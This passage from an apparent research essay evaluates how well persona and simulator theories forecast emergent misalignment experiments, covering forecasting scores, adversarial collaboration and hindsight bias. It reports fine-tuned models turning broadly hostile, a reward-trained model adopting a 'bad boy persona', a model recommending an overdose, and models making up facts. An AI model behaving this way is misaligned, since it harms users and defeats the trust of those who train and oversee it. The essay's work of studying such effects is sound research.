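The choice of experiments also affects how much a theory appears to improve forecasts. Evans's team trained a model on 90 harmless personal facts that all fit Adolf Hitler, and it answered as Hitler whenever the prompt included an instruction from the training data. A persona theory is most useful for predicting experiments like this, because the data point to one famous character. It is less useful for predicting what happens when a model is trained to put dates in a different format. If persona theorists choose all the experiments, their theory may appear to help far more than it would in ordinary use. A skeptic could bias the test the other way by choosing only experiments like the one with dates.

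Ning and colleagues chose their OpenML tasks by lottery, using only information available before the experiments. Researchers could choose behavior experiments the same way, by having supporters and skeptics each submit candidates and drawing from the combined list. The list should include experiments in which both sides expect nothing to happen, since a useful theory also helps people recognize such experiments.

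### Getting a probability out of a theory

Most psychological theories of model behavior don't provide probabilities. Ning and colleagues' AI system also rarely gave numbers by default. It made a numerical prediction in one of 60 cases when they asked for an ordinary explanation of a planned change, and in 59 of 60 when they explicitly asked for numbers.

The more specific explanations predicted the direction of the effect correctly 58% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary ones. Predicting an improvement every time would have done about as well. The explanations' 80% ranges contained the result only 56% of the time. When a theorist has to give a number, it may come from her general optimism rather than her theory.

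She could show where it comes from by listing the characters who might produce the training data, the probability of each, and how often each would misbehave. The forecast is then the sum, over all the characters, of

probability of the character × chance that this character gives a harmful answer.

One supporter of simulator theory, the view that a language model simulates characters from its training text, came close to doing this for the insecure code. They listed people who might keep adding security holes without saying so, including a hacker, a disgruntled employee, a professor's assistant preparing teaching examples, and an internet troll who does it for fun. Most would behave normally in other conversations, but the troll would be unpleasant everywhere. The supporter gave the troll a probability of at most about 20%.

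Suppose the troll gives harmful answers 90% of the time and the others 2% of the time. With a 20% chance of the troll, the forecast is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.02, or about 20% harmful answers. That matches the original study's main figure, but the supporter already knew the result. Someone who gave the troll a 5% chance would have predicted about 6%. Simulator theory doesn't determine which probability to give the troll.

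People who accept the same theory may therefore make very different forecasts. They may even disagree about the direction of an effect, as supporters of the Waluigi thesis could have over whether base models would show emergent misalignment. In a fair test, several supporters would write their explanations separately, and forecasters would receive every explanation. The average improvement in their forecasts would show how much the theory usually helps, and the spread would show how much that depends on who applies it. Reporting only the explanation that worked best would bring back the selection problem that affects published forecasts.

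Supporters should also be able to say that their theory makes no prediction. The team could then use the description forecast in place of the matched one, so the gain would be zero. A theory that applies to few experiments would earn little credit, but its supporters would have no reason to invent numbers.

### Letting rivals choose the test

Another way to reduce the number of experiments is to choose ones on which the theories disagree. Suppose one theorist gives a result an 80% chance, another gives it 30%, and the true probability is 80%. After about ten independent experiments, the first theorist's expected advantage in Brier loss reaches two standard errors. If the forecasts are 55% and 50%, and the true probability is 55%, it takes about 1,600 experiments.

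The theorists could find such experiments through adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with conflicting theories jointly design a study to test their predictions. They agree beforehand on what to measure, what each theory predicts and how to analyze the data.

For example, a persona theorist might work with a colleague who thinks any harmful training data weakens a model's restraint. They could train one model on plumbing advice that is bad because the plumber is careless, and another on advice that is bad because he wants to flood the house. The two sets of advice would do equal damage if followed. The persona theorist expects the second model to be much more hostile in other conversations, and her colleague expects little difference. Each researcher gives a probability that the second model will give at least twice as many hostile answers as the first.

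For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 researchers from 13 adversarial collaborations, most of them in psychology and economics. Most found these projects harder than ordinary ones, partly because the two sides defined their variables differently and argued at length over methods. But having to justify each choice helped some of them notice arbitrary ones. Serious personal conflict was rare, and one team avoided arguments over the analysis by leaving it to a neutral co-author.

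The participants rarely gave up their theories. More often they came away with a better idea of when each side was right. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Another reported that the results weren't statistically significant in either direction, and thought nobody had changed their mind. A team that runs too few experiments can also expect inconclusive results that change nobody's mind.

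These findings probably make the method look easier than it is. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and everyone who responded came from a project that had produced a publication or was close to finishing, so the findings leave out abandoned collaborations. The people who rated the finished work highly had also done that work themselves.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* is a precedent in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 experts and general forecasters who disagreed about how dangerous AI will be over the next century. The participants who were more concerned put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 20%. Nobody can score that forecast for decades, but researchers who disagree about the result of a fine-tuning experiment can run it and find out within days.

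One forum commenter has suggested that the two sides in a dispute about AI should also bet publicly on the experiment and agree in advance that the loser will concede. This would make it harder for both to claim afterwards that the result supported them.

A bet between two experts tests the experts as well as their theories, since the winner may know more about fine-tuning. Combining the collaboration with Ning and colleagues' design would help separate the two. Each expert would write an explanation of the planned experiment, and neutral forecasters would make predictions after reading one explanation, the other or neither. But the results would apply only to the kind of experiment the experts disagreed about. A theory could outperform its rival in every such test and still add nothing to ordinary forecasts, where both theories predict the same result.

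### Scoring simulator theory after the results

So far, people have mostly judged psychological theories against results that were already public. The most thorough attempt is a pair of 2026 forum posts by the supporter who listed the possible writers of the insecure code. This supporter reviewed eight papers published between June 2024 and December 2025, judging how predictable each result was from simulator theory and how strongly it supports the theory, and concluded that the theory is well supported and very useful.

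The argument has strengths. Janus published simulator theory in a 2022 essay, so nobody designed it to fit these papers. It explains the effects of insecure code and of numbers with bad associations in the same way, and it implies that base models should show the effect too, because they have already learned about malicious people from their training text.

The theory also suggests that different kinds of bad training data should have different effects. Someone who gives dangerous medical advice may be malicious, or may be ignorant and overconfident. OpenAI's researchers found that models trained on bad advice very often made up facts, while the model trained on insecure code rarely did.

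The author also points out that Evans's team had read Janus's essay but wasn't trying to test it. Researchers who look for confirmation can usually find some, so results that others came across by accident are better evidence. The posts also describe several of the papers as adding little new evidence, and acknowledge that supporters of the theory could have run these experiments at least a year earlier but didn't.

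Nobody can calculate from these posts how much the theory improves a forecast over the description alone, because the author already knew the results. A theory can make a known result seem unsurprising without improving forecasts. Fischhoff and Beyth's students also found events less surprising once they knew what had happened.

The posts' estimates of the strength of evidence also compare simulator theory with random chance, not with a rival theory. OpenAI's researchers rewarded a reasoning model for writing insecure code, and it later wrote, while deciding how to answer a question about gender roles, that it should play a "bad boy persona". The author counts this result as ten bits or more of evidence for simulator theory, which means that it was at least about 1,000 times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. But a rival theory would do much better than chance if it merely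 expected a model trained on bad behavior to write about behaving badly. If simulator theory gave the result a 50% chance and the rival gave it 10%, the result would be five times as likely under simulator theory, or about 2.3 bits of evidence.

The author is unsure how many bits some of the other results are worth, and asks readers who don't use the theory how surprising they found them. These readers would be answering after seeing the results, so their answers would be subject to hindsight.

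The eight papers are also far from independent. Most of them study emergent misalignment, several share researchers, and they became well known because they found something striking. Schreiber and Goldstein's more complete results show insecure code producing significant misalignment in only seven of 24 runs on open models. A supporter of simulator theory who had given each run an 80% chance of significant misalignment would have an average Brier loss of about 0.47, compared with 0.25 for someone who said 50% every time. The theory doesn't require a forecast of 80%, but the posts don't specify which forecast would follow from it.

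The posts offer one piece of evidence from before the emergent misalignment paper. More than a year earlier, the same author had warned that language models learn deceit, flattery and other tricks from human writing, and that training that rewards good ratings will strengthen any trick that fools the raters. The author now says this shows emergent misalignment was obvious in advance. The warning was sensible, but it was about a different kind of training, in which the model is rewarded for deceiving people, and it did not include a prediction that a model trained on insecure code would recommend an overdose to someone who is bored.

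Researchers could still test whether such writings would have helped. Wen and colleagues give June 2024 as GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff, so its training data shouldn't include the results that Evans's team published in 2025. Someone could ask it to predict those results from a description of the experiments alone, with Janus's essay added, and with an essay of similar length about another theory added instead. But Janus's essay may have been in the training data, which would make the comparison understate how much the essay helps. A researcher choosing essays today also knows which ones fit the results, so she should test every widely read theory from before 2025, including those since forgotten.
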